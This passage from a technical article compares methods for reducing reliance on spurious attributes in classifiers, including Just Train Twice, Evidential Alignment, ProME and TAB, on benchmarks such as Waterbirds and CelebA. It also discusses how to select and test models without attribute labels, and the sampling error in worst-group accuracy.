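The selected examples fit this explanation on only some of the benchmarks. On CivilComments, 24% of them came from the worst group, compared with 7% of all held-out comments. On CelebA, only 2% showed blond men, compared with 1% of all held-out photographs, yet SELF scored ten points higher than class balancing with the whole held-out set. Random selection also beat class balancing on CelebA on average, though its scores varied widely. Much of the gain on CelebA therefore seems to come from adjusting the layer slightly on a small set of examples instead of refitting it from scratch. LaBonte and colleagues also conclude that group balance alone doesn't explain their results.

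A developer who has no separate held-out set can reserve 5% of the training data for class-balanced refitting, as LaBonte and colleagues did without attribute labels at any stage. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI. It barely changed on Waterbirds, going from 72.6% to 72.4%.

### Why Waterbirds flatters these methods

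That last result is 20 points below the 92.6% that the same method reaches on Waterbirds when it uses validation pictures. Each class in the validation set is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so a method that draws the two classes equally often from that set also balances the groups. The method needs no attribute labels only because the makers of the dataset knew every background and arranged the pictures accordingly.

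Refitting without any balancing gives 88.0% on Waterbirds, far above standard training. On CelebA, whose validation set is as skewed as its training set, it gives 41.9%, slightly below standard training.

Evidential Alignment, Ye and colleagues' method, benefits in the same way. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 92.2% with half of the validation set and 83.0% with a tenth of it, or about 120 pictures. Wang and colleagues measured the effect in a method that uses attribute labels to refit the last layer. On Waterbirds, refitting on group-balanced validation pictures gave 92.5%, compared with 73.8% on group-balanced training pictures. The gap was only 1.8 points on CelebA, where even the smallest training group has 1,387 photographs. The gap on Waterbirds is probably due mainly to the shortage of waterbirds on land, though part of it may arise because the network had already seen the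 training pictures.

The even split in the validation pictures makes it easier to choose settings for Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, but they gain less from it than methods that refit the last layer, because they don't train on those pictures. Their lower scores on Waterbirds may therefore understate how well they compare with those methods, and CelebA is the fairer test.

### Evidential Alignment and ProME

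Evidential Alignment refits the last layer twice. The first time, the layer learns to produce an amount of evidence *e*<sub>k</sub> ≥ 0 for each of the *K* classes. The uncertainty of a prediction is then

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)}$$

With two classes, *u* is 1 when there is no evidence for either and 0.1 when there are 18 units of evidence for one and none for the other. The second time, the method balances the classes and gives each correctly classified example a weight of 1 and each misclassified one a weight of *u*. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

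Because *u* can't exceed 1, Ye and colleagues' formula never gives a misclassified example more weight than a correctly classified one, though they describe it as giving misclassified examples more. Confident mistakes get very little weight, which is nearly the opposite of Just Train Twice. Ye and colleagues seem to assume that only uncertain mistakes are informative.

The method uses class labels from half of the validation set. Ye and colleagues write that they choose its settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires no attribute labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. The extra steps improve on LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining by about 10 points on CelebA and MultiNLI, where class balancing is weakest, but give no improvement on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

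Ye and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, a newer type of image network than ResNet-50. On Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy rose from 49.4% to 86.4%. On the CheXpert X-rays, with race and gender as the spurious attributes, the method reached 73.6%, compared with 22.0% for standard training and 72.7% for deep feature reweighting. The small lead over deep feature reweighting is weak evidence that the method is better, because the test set has only 54 X-rays without a finding, divided among six combinations of race and gender.

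The same three researchers published another method, *ShortcutProbe*, in 2025. Ye and colleagues cite it among methods that retrain a classifier on balanced data or on examples that a biased model gets wrong.

ProME, from August 2026, combines inferred environments with a refitted last layer. During training, it averages the features of each class to get a prototype μ. It then gives each example a margin

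$$m = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{\text{other}})$$

where φ(*x*) stands for the example's features. If a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.3 to the average waterbird and 0.6 to the average landbird, its margin is −0.3. ProME puts the half of the training set with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in another. It then penalises the network for having different losses in the two halves, along with a penalty like the one EIIL uses. As with the clustering methods, the assumption is that the minority examples resemble the wrong class.

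Wang and colleagues report that pictures with an unusual background make up 68% of the low-margin half on Waterbirds and 1% of the high-margin half. These figures can't describe the training set, which has only 240 such pictures out of 4,795. Even if all 240 were in the low-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it. The two environments the network trains on are therefore much more alike than the reported percentages suggest.

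This stage uses no attribute labels, but the next one refits the last layer on the whole validation set with the groups balanced, which requires an attribute label for every validation example. The method's worst-group accuracy seems to depend mostly on these labels. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds, including one without the penalty and one that took the margins from an older, frozen network. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. After refitting, the version without the penalty did as well as the one with it.

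ProME scores 78.7% on the sixteen-group version of CivilComments, 8.6 points above the published score for deep feature reweighting. The first-stage versions also scored within 0.34 points of each other there in a shortened run, so this lead may come from something other than the inferred environments.

The table compares the methods on the other three benchmarks.

| Method | Attribute labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
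|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | model selection | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Pseudo-attributes | none | 71.4% | 82.5% | – |
| XRM with Group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% | – |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | none | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Evidential Alignment | none | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| Learning from Failure | model selection | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| EIIL | model selection | 78.7% | 83.3% | – |
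| Just Train Twice | model selection | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| SELF | model selection | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | last layer and model selection | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |
| ProME | last layer and model selection | 93.1% | 89.3% | – |
| Group DRO | all training examples and model selection | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

*Worst-group accuracy, from Liu and colleagues, LaBonte and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues.*

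The scores come from different set-ups, and the second column isn't always reliable. Ye and colleagues list Learning from Failure as using no attribute labels, but they quote scores that Liu and colleagues got by tuning with attribute labels. If XRM's scores hold up, it matches Group DRO on CelebA with no attribute labels at any stage before testing. On MultiNLI, the best method without attribute labels is still about three points behind Group DRO.

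### When the assumptions fail

These benchmarks suit the methods because networks learn backgrounds and gender easily. If the spurious attribute is harder to learn, an early network may not rely on it yet, and its errors will then be spread across all the groups. On MultiNLI, the error set in Just Train Twice had about 60,000 sentence pairs, nearly a third of the training data. The worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data, so giving the error set more weight does little to single out that group.

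A network can also learn in the reverse of the order that a method relies on. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early network was less biased than the finished one. Adjusting the last layer on comments that the early network got wrong gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.8%, at least 13 points lower than adjusting it on random comments or on comments where the two networks disagreed.

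A first model can't identify minority examples if the training set has none. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, a network that relies on the background makes no errors, so there are none to upweight. LaBonte and colleagues expect their methods to do poorly in that case. They mention two better-suited methods, which train several networks to fit the same data while disagreeing as much as possible. One network may then use the bird and another the background, but someone still has to decide which to keep. These methods also do worse than others when the training set contains some minority examples.

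A nearly empty group is also a problem. LaBonte and colleagues cut the pictures with unusual backgrounds in the Waterbirds refitting set to a fortieth of their original number, which left fewer than ten. Worst-group accuracy fell to 53.5%, well below that of standard training.

The third problem is wrong class labels. If 5% of each class breaks the correlation and a random 5% of the labels are wrong, a first model that relies only on the spurious attribute will produce an error set in which half the examples are ordinary ones with wrong labels. Clustering has the same weakness, because a landbird labelled "waterbird" lies close to the other landbirds and looks like a member of the minority group.

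LaBonte and colleagues found signs of this when they selected the held-out examples with the highest losses. On CivilComments, the refitted layer classified only 0.4% of the selected comments correctly, so most of them were either mislabelled or too hard for the network's features. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 62.7%. On MultiNLI, the layer classified only 0.2% of the selected pairs correctly, yet worst-group accuracy was 72.2%, so such examples don't always do harm.

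Evidential Alignment should cope better with wrong labels, because it gives little weight to confident mistakes. But it also gives little weight to a real waterbird on land if the network confidently predicts "landbird". That picture and one of a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" can have the same background, label and prediction, but a person can tell them apart by looking at the bird. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, that would mean checking an error set of about 257 pictures, which would cost about $13 at five cents each.

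## How do you choose and test a model without attribute labels?

Nearly every debiasing method has settings to choose, such as how long Just Train Twice trains its first network before collecting the errors. If the validation set has attribute labels, a developer can choose the settings by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy doesn't require those labels, but it tends to select models that rely on the spurious attribute.

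Most researchers avoid the problem by using attribute labels. The appendix to *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) lists 16 methods that train without attribute labels, and nine of them need the labels on validation data. This was still common in 2026, when Wang and colleagues compared ProME with ten other debiasing methods that train without attribute labels. ProME and all the others except XRM used the labels on validation data.

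### Why average accuracy favours biased models

Validation sets, like ordinary test sets, usually share the spurious correlation in the training data. In the Waterbirds training set, 5.0% of the pictures have an unusual background. Suppose the validation set has the same mix. One model is right on 99% of the usual pictures and 60% of the unusual ones, and another is right on 97% and 85%. Their average accuracies are 97.0% and 96.4%, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would keep the first model. At this mix, a one-point loss on the usual pictures cancels a 19-point gain on the unusual ones.

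Real models show the same conflict. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, report that standard training on CelebA had an average accuracy of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, while Group DRO had 92.7% and 85.7%. Choosing between these two models by average accuracy would favour standard training, which gains 2.8 points on average but loses 51 on the worst group.

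Stopping training when average validation accuracy falls can also end it too soon. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues followed a network through 50 passes over Waterbirds. The network first learned to rely on the background, and later had to stop doing so to get the unusual pictures right. During that change, accuracy on unusual validation pictures kept rising, but accuracy on the usual ones fell for several passes before recovering. Average accuracy fell too, because the usual pictures are the large majority.

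Many developers stop training when validation accuracy stops improving. In their main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stopped if it hadn't risen by more than a tenth of a percentage point in five passes through the training data. Under this rule, a temporary dip in accuracy that lasts longer than five passes ends training while the network is still becoming less biased.

### The price of unawareness

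Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the cost of choosing without attribute labels by what they call the price of unawareness. If WGA(*s*) is the worst-group accuracy on test data of a model trained with settings *s*, and *s*<sub>avg</sub> are the settings with the highest average validation accuracy, then

$$\text{price of unawareness} = \frac{\max_s\ \text{WGA}(s)}{\text{WGA}(s_{\text{avg}})}$$

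The ratio of the best candidate's worst-group accuracy to the chosen model's is 1 when choosing by average accuracy finds the best candidate. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, the ratio was 1.36. The chosen model's worst-group accuracy was 44.5%, so the developer would have discarded a model they had already trained that reached about 60%.

The researchers tested the methods on six datasets:

- Odd–even digits: handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour matches the class 99% of the time.
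- Ten digits: digits in ten colours, where each digit has its usual colour 98% of the time.
- Waterbirds, with the validation and test pictures reweighted to the training mix when calculating average accuracy.
- CelebA, with 15% of the training photographs to save time.
- Actions: photographs of six activities, each usually shown in one kind of scene, such as climbing on rock walls.
- Birds: 200 species with no known spurious attribute.

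The reweighting on Waterbirds matters because the validation set has equal numbers of usual and unusual backgrounds. Without reweighting, average accuracy would favour less biased models, and the test would not measure the problem it was designed for.

For each method, the researchers tried a range of settings, trained three models at each one, and kept the settings with the best average validation accuracy. They tried seven settings for Learning from Failure and 25 combinations for Just Train Twice on most datasets. They also tried seven settings for MaskTune, which hides the parts of each picture that a trained model relies on most, then trains the model for one more pass. TAB is the researchers' own method. Only Group DRO used attribute labels, for both training and selection.

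| Method | Odd–even digits | Ten digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.0% (1.12) | 47.0% (1.00) | 44.9% (1.03) | 34.8% (1.01) | 29.6% (1.00) |
| Learning from Failure | 3.0% (5.26) | 48.5% (1.29) | 51.1% (1.32) | 40.0% (1.68) | 29.6% (1.30) |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3% (1.25) | 57.2% (1.08) | 44.5% (1.36) | 37.8% (1.25) | 31.0% (1.23) |
| MaskTune | 72.8% (1.00) | 13.9% (1.95) | 35.7% (1.53) | 37.0% (1.07) | 17.6% (2.39) |
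| TAB | 81.9% (1.00) | 63.3% (1.00) | 55.9% (1.00) | 40.0% (1.00) | 38.9% (1.00) |
| Group DRO | 57.7% | 59.3% | 68.5% | 85.7% | – |

*Worst-group accuracy, with the price of unawareness in brackets, from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The action photographs have no attribute labels, so their column gives the accuracy on the worst class.*

The highest price, 5.26 for Learning from Failure on odd–even digits, reflects a low base: the selected model scored 3.0%, and even the best setting reached only about 16%. Just Train Twice lost more percentage points on the same task, despite a price of only 1.25, because its best candidate reached about 99%. A ratio exaggerates losses from a low base, so the price should always appear with the accuracy. The researchers also dropped candidates with a worst-group accuracy of zero, because the price could otherwise be infinite.

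On the two standard image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, selecting a setting by average accuracy was often worse than choosing one at random. On Waterbirds, the candidate settings for Just Train Twice had an average worst-group accuracy of 49.6%, five points above the selected one, and those for MaskTune averaged 46.8%, 11 points above the selected one. On CelebA, a random choice would have been better for Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice but worse for MaskTune. On the digits, selecting by average accuracy beat a random choice for every method, with gains ranging from less than a point for Learning from Failure to 34 points for MaskTune, both on the odd–even task.

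Learning from Failure shows how selecting settings by average accuracy goes wrong. Its setting *q* controls how strongly the first network ignores hard examples. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried seven values from 0.05 to 0.95, and 0.05 gave the best average accuracy on five of the six datasets. At that value, if the first network gives an example's correct class a probability of 4%, the example keeps 85% of its usual effect on training, compared with 20% at *q* = 0.5. The first network is meant to be biased, but at 0.05 it is close to an ordinary one. The best values for worst-group accuracy were 0.75 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA.

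These figures probably understate how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing a model without attribute labels. The best candidate for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds reached about 60%, far below the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues published. Part of the difference may come from the network, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18. But they also reused the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters that they had chosen for standard training by average accuracy, and the figures cover only the settings they varied afterwards.

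Some other methods are less sensitive to their settings. Park and colleagues tried seven combinations of SCER's two settings on ColorMNIST, with colour matching the class 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 72.8%, so choosing the wrong combination would have reduced it by a factor of at most 1.03. However, SCER needs attribute labels for training, so its users could also use those labels to choose the settings.

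### TAB, a method with no settings of its own

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed TAB, short for Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation, to make the choice unnecessary. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way and record its loss on every training example after each pass. Stop once it fits the training data.
2. Within each class, use *k*-means, a standard clustering program, to divide the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories.
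3. Add random copies from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Just Train Twice has to stop training its first network at the right moment, because a network that has fitted the training data no longer makes errors on it. TAB records each example's loss after every pass through the data. Suppose a picture of a waterbird on water has losses of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 after three passes, and a picture of one on land has losses of 2.5, 1.2 and 0.1. The final losses are almost equal, but the loss histories are 2.4 units apart, so clustering can still separate the two pictures.

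Copying also removes the need to choose how much extra weight each error gets, as Just Train Twice requires, because TAB calculates the number of copies from the cluster sizes. If a class of 1,000 examples splits into clusters of 900 and 100, TAB adds 800 copies of examples from the smaller cluster. This relies on most examples in that cluster breaking the spurious correlation. Examples with wrong class labels can also have high losses for a long time, and TAB would copy those too.

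TAB beat the other methods that don't use attribute labels on the digits, Waterbirds and the action photographs. On the digits it even beat Group DRO, though Group DRO's score on odd–even digits had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. On CelebA, TAB reached only 40.0%, the same as Learning from Failure and five points above standard training. Group DRO reached 85.7%.

The result was weak partly because the smaller clusters contained only 41% of the blond men. It may also have been weak because TAB balances the clusters within each class but not the classes themselves. Blond people make up about 15% of the training photographs, and LaBonte and colleagues had found that balancing the classes helps on CelebA.

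TAB also found 41% of the unusual pictures in Waterbirds, but it did better there. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that unusual pictures made up 66.5% of the enlarged set. That figure can't be right, because half of the enlarged set comes from the larger clusters, where unusual pictures make up only a few per cent. If the figure describes the smaller clusters instead, the share in the enlarged set would be about 35%, still seven times the original share.

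TAB's figure of 1.00 is true by definition, since the researchers count only one candidate, and doesn't mean that TAB makes the best use of the data. Judging by the table, the best settings of Learning from Failure would have reached about 67% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, well above TAB. TAB also uses the learning rate and penalty from standard training, and average validation accuracy determines when training of its final network stops, so a developer's choices can still favour a biased model.

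TAB takes less computing time than searching over the settings of Just Train Twice or MaskTune. On the ten-digit task, one run of TAB took up to 2.5 times as long as standard training, because it trains two networks. But a full search over Just Train Twice's settings took 14.8 times as long as TAB, and a search over MaskTune's took 1.14 times as long. The loss histories also need little space. For all of CelebA's training photographs and 150 passes, TAB would store 24 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes.

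A developer who doesn't know whether the data has a spurious attribute also needs a method that does little harm when it doesn't. On the 200 bird species, TAB's average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for standard training and about 70% for Just Train Twice and MaskTune.

### Selecting by class accuracy

You can also select a model by worst-class accuracy, its accuracy on the class where it does worst. *Change is Hard*, the 2023 benchmark study by Yang and colleagues, used this rule when no attribute labels were available, as did Ye and colleagues for Evidential Alignment.

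The rule helps when the worst group belongs to a rare or difficult class. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's validation photographs but 6.0% of the blond people in it, so their errors affect class accuracy much more than average accuracy, though the effect is still small. Suppose one model correctly classifies 92% of blond women and 40% of blond men, and another correctly classifies 88% and 80%. Their accuracies on the blond class are 88.9% and 87.5%. If blond is the worst class for both, the rule selects the first model, which misclassifies 60% of blond men.

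When the spurious correlation is equally strong in every class, class accuracy can fail to reveal it at all. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95.0% of the waterbirds and 95.0% of the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set. Its worst-class accuracy would therefore be 95.0%, although its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Even a good debiased model could have a lower worst-class accuracy. Choosing by worst-class accuracy works much better on the actual validation set, where half of each class has an unusual background and the same classifier would score only 50%.

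Ye and colleagues say they tested selection by average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy, but they don't report how the three compare. The CheXpert validation set has only 49 X-rays without a finding. The researchers used half of these for selection, so a single X-ray changes the accuracy on that class by about four points.

They quote one direct comparison, for a method called BAM. It gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, and can select the candidate model whose accuracy differs least between the classes. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 70.8% with this rule and 71.2% when attribute labels guided the selection. On CivilComments it was 79.3% either way. Selecting without attribute labels evidently made little difference to BAM's worst-group accuracy on these two text datasets. But the background-only bird classifier would also do well under this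 rule, since its accuracy is the same for both classes.

### How ProME selects

ProME needs attribute labels for selection. Wang and colleagues argue that developers choose too early when a method refits the last layer, because a network with poor worst-group accuracy may have good features and only a bad last layer. ProME therefore refits first and chooses afterwards:

1. Save the network at several fixed points in training, and also at the point where its worst-group validation accuracy is highest.
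2. For each saved network, fit a new last layer on the validation set, giving every group equal weight.
3. Choose the strength of the penalty on that layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the layer on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. Then fit the layer again on the whole set.
4. Keep the network and last layer with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

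Steps 1, 2 and 4 all use attribute labels, so the method can't help a developer who has none.

Comparing several networks may be worthwhile for those who do have labels. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 86.9% when the researchers refitted a single saved network, 89.3% when they chose among networks saved at fixed points, and 89.9% when they chose among randomly saved ones. However, the test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group each time, the gain is four or five more men classified correctly.

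In step 4, ProME scores each last layer on the same examples it used to fit that layer, so the scores are too high. This can distort the ranking because the scores are not all inflated by the same amount. Some features make the validation examples easier to memorise than others, and the rule can favour those features. Holding back part of the validation set for step 4 would avoid this, but would leave fewer examples of the smallest group for both fitting and scoring.

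### Sampling error in worst-group accuracy

Even correct attribute labels give only a rough measurement when the minority group is small. If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p*, and the test uses *n* of the group's members, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CelebA's full validation set has 182 blond men. If a model's true accuracy on them is 88%, the standard error is 2.4 points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between about 83% and 93%. A random 5% of the set has about nine blond men, which raises the standard error to 11 points. Delzer and Bender's validation sets have two minority examples, so the measured accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

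Choosing between models is harder than measuring one. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 88% and 80% on the minority group and make their errors independently. With nine examples from that group, the worse model scores higher 21% of the time, and the two tie another 24% of the time. With 182 examples, the worse model scores higher about 2% of the time.

In practice, both models see the same examples and often make the same mistakes, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the examples on which they disagree count. If model A alone is right on *b* examples and model B alone is right on *c*, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

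$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 182 blond men, model A alone classifies 12 correctly and model B alone classifies 5 correctly. A's accuracy is 3.8 points higher, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Comparing many models makes the winner look better than it is. If 25 models all have a true accuracy of 88% and err independently, the highest score on 182 examples will be about 93%. On nine examples, at least one model will almost certainly score 100%. A developer therefore needs separate test data to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

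The same effect inflates the price of unawareness, because its numerator is the highest test score among the candidates. Suppose all 25 settings of Just Train Twice produced models that classify 40% of blond men correctly. If their errors were independent, the highest score on CelebA's 180 test photographs of blond men would be about 47%. Dividing that by a typical candidate's 40% gives a ratio of 1.18, even though the settings are equally good. The effect would be smaller if the models shared errors or if scores were averaged over several runs. Luck may still explain part of Just Train Twice's 1.25 on CelebA, but Learning from Failure's 1.68, from seven settings, is too large to explain this way.

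### Why a test for a particular bias needs labels

A method can train and select a model without attribute labels, but measuring the model's worst-group accuracy requires information about the groups. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 photographs, and 50 of the 1,000 belong to a minority group. The 50 errors could all be in that group or all outside it, so the model's accuracy on the group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

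A very accurate model does give a limited guarantee. If a group makes up a fraction α of the test data and average accuracy is *A*, the group's accuracy is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-A}{\alpha}$$

If a model's average accuracy is 99% and a group makes up 5% of the data, the model's accuracy on that group must be at least 80%. If the group makes up only 1%, its accuracy could be zero. The developer also has to know the group's share of the data, α, which normally means labelling a sample.

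Some test sets have no attribute labels but contain the same information in another form. The test photographs in the action dataset show people climbing or fishing in unusual scenes, so low accuracy suggests that the model relies on the scene. To choose those photographs, somebody had to decide that the scene was the attribute to test and look at where each action took place. Pasting the same bird onto water and then onto land also tests for reliance on the background, and whoever makes the pictures knows the background of each one.

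Predicted attribute labels are risky for testing because mistakes in them can hide a model's poor accuracy on the minority group. Suppose a program puts 200 photographs in that group but only 100 belong there. If the model is right on 50% of the real members and 98% of the others, its measured accuracy on the group is 74%. Having a person check which of the 200 belong would reveal the 50% accuracy, provided the members that the program missed are no harder or easier for the model than the ones it found.

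Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues needed attribute labels on their test data as well, both to show that TAB works and to calculate the price of unawareness. A developer who has no attribute labels can run TAB, but can't tell whether the result is closer to its 11-point gain on Waterbirds or its five-point gain on CelebA.
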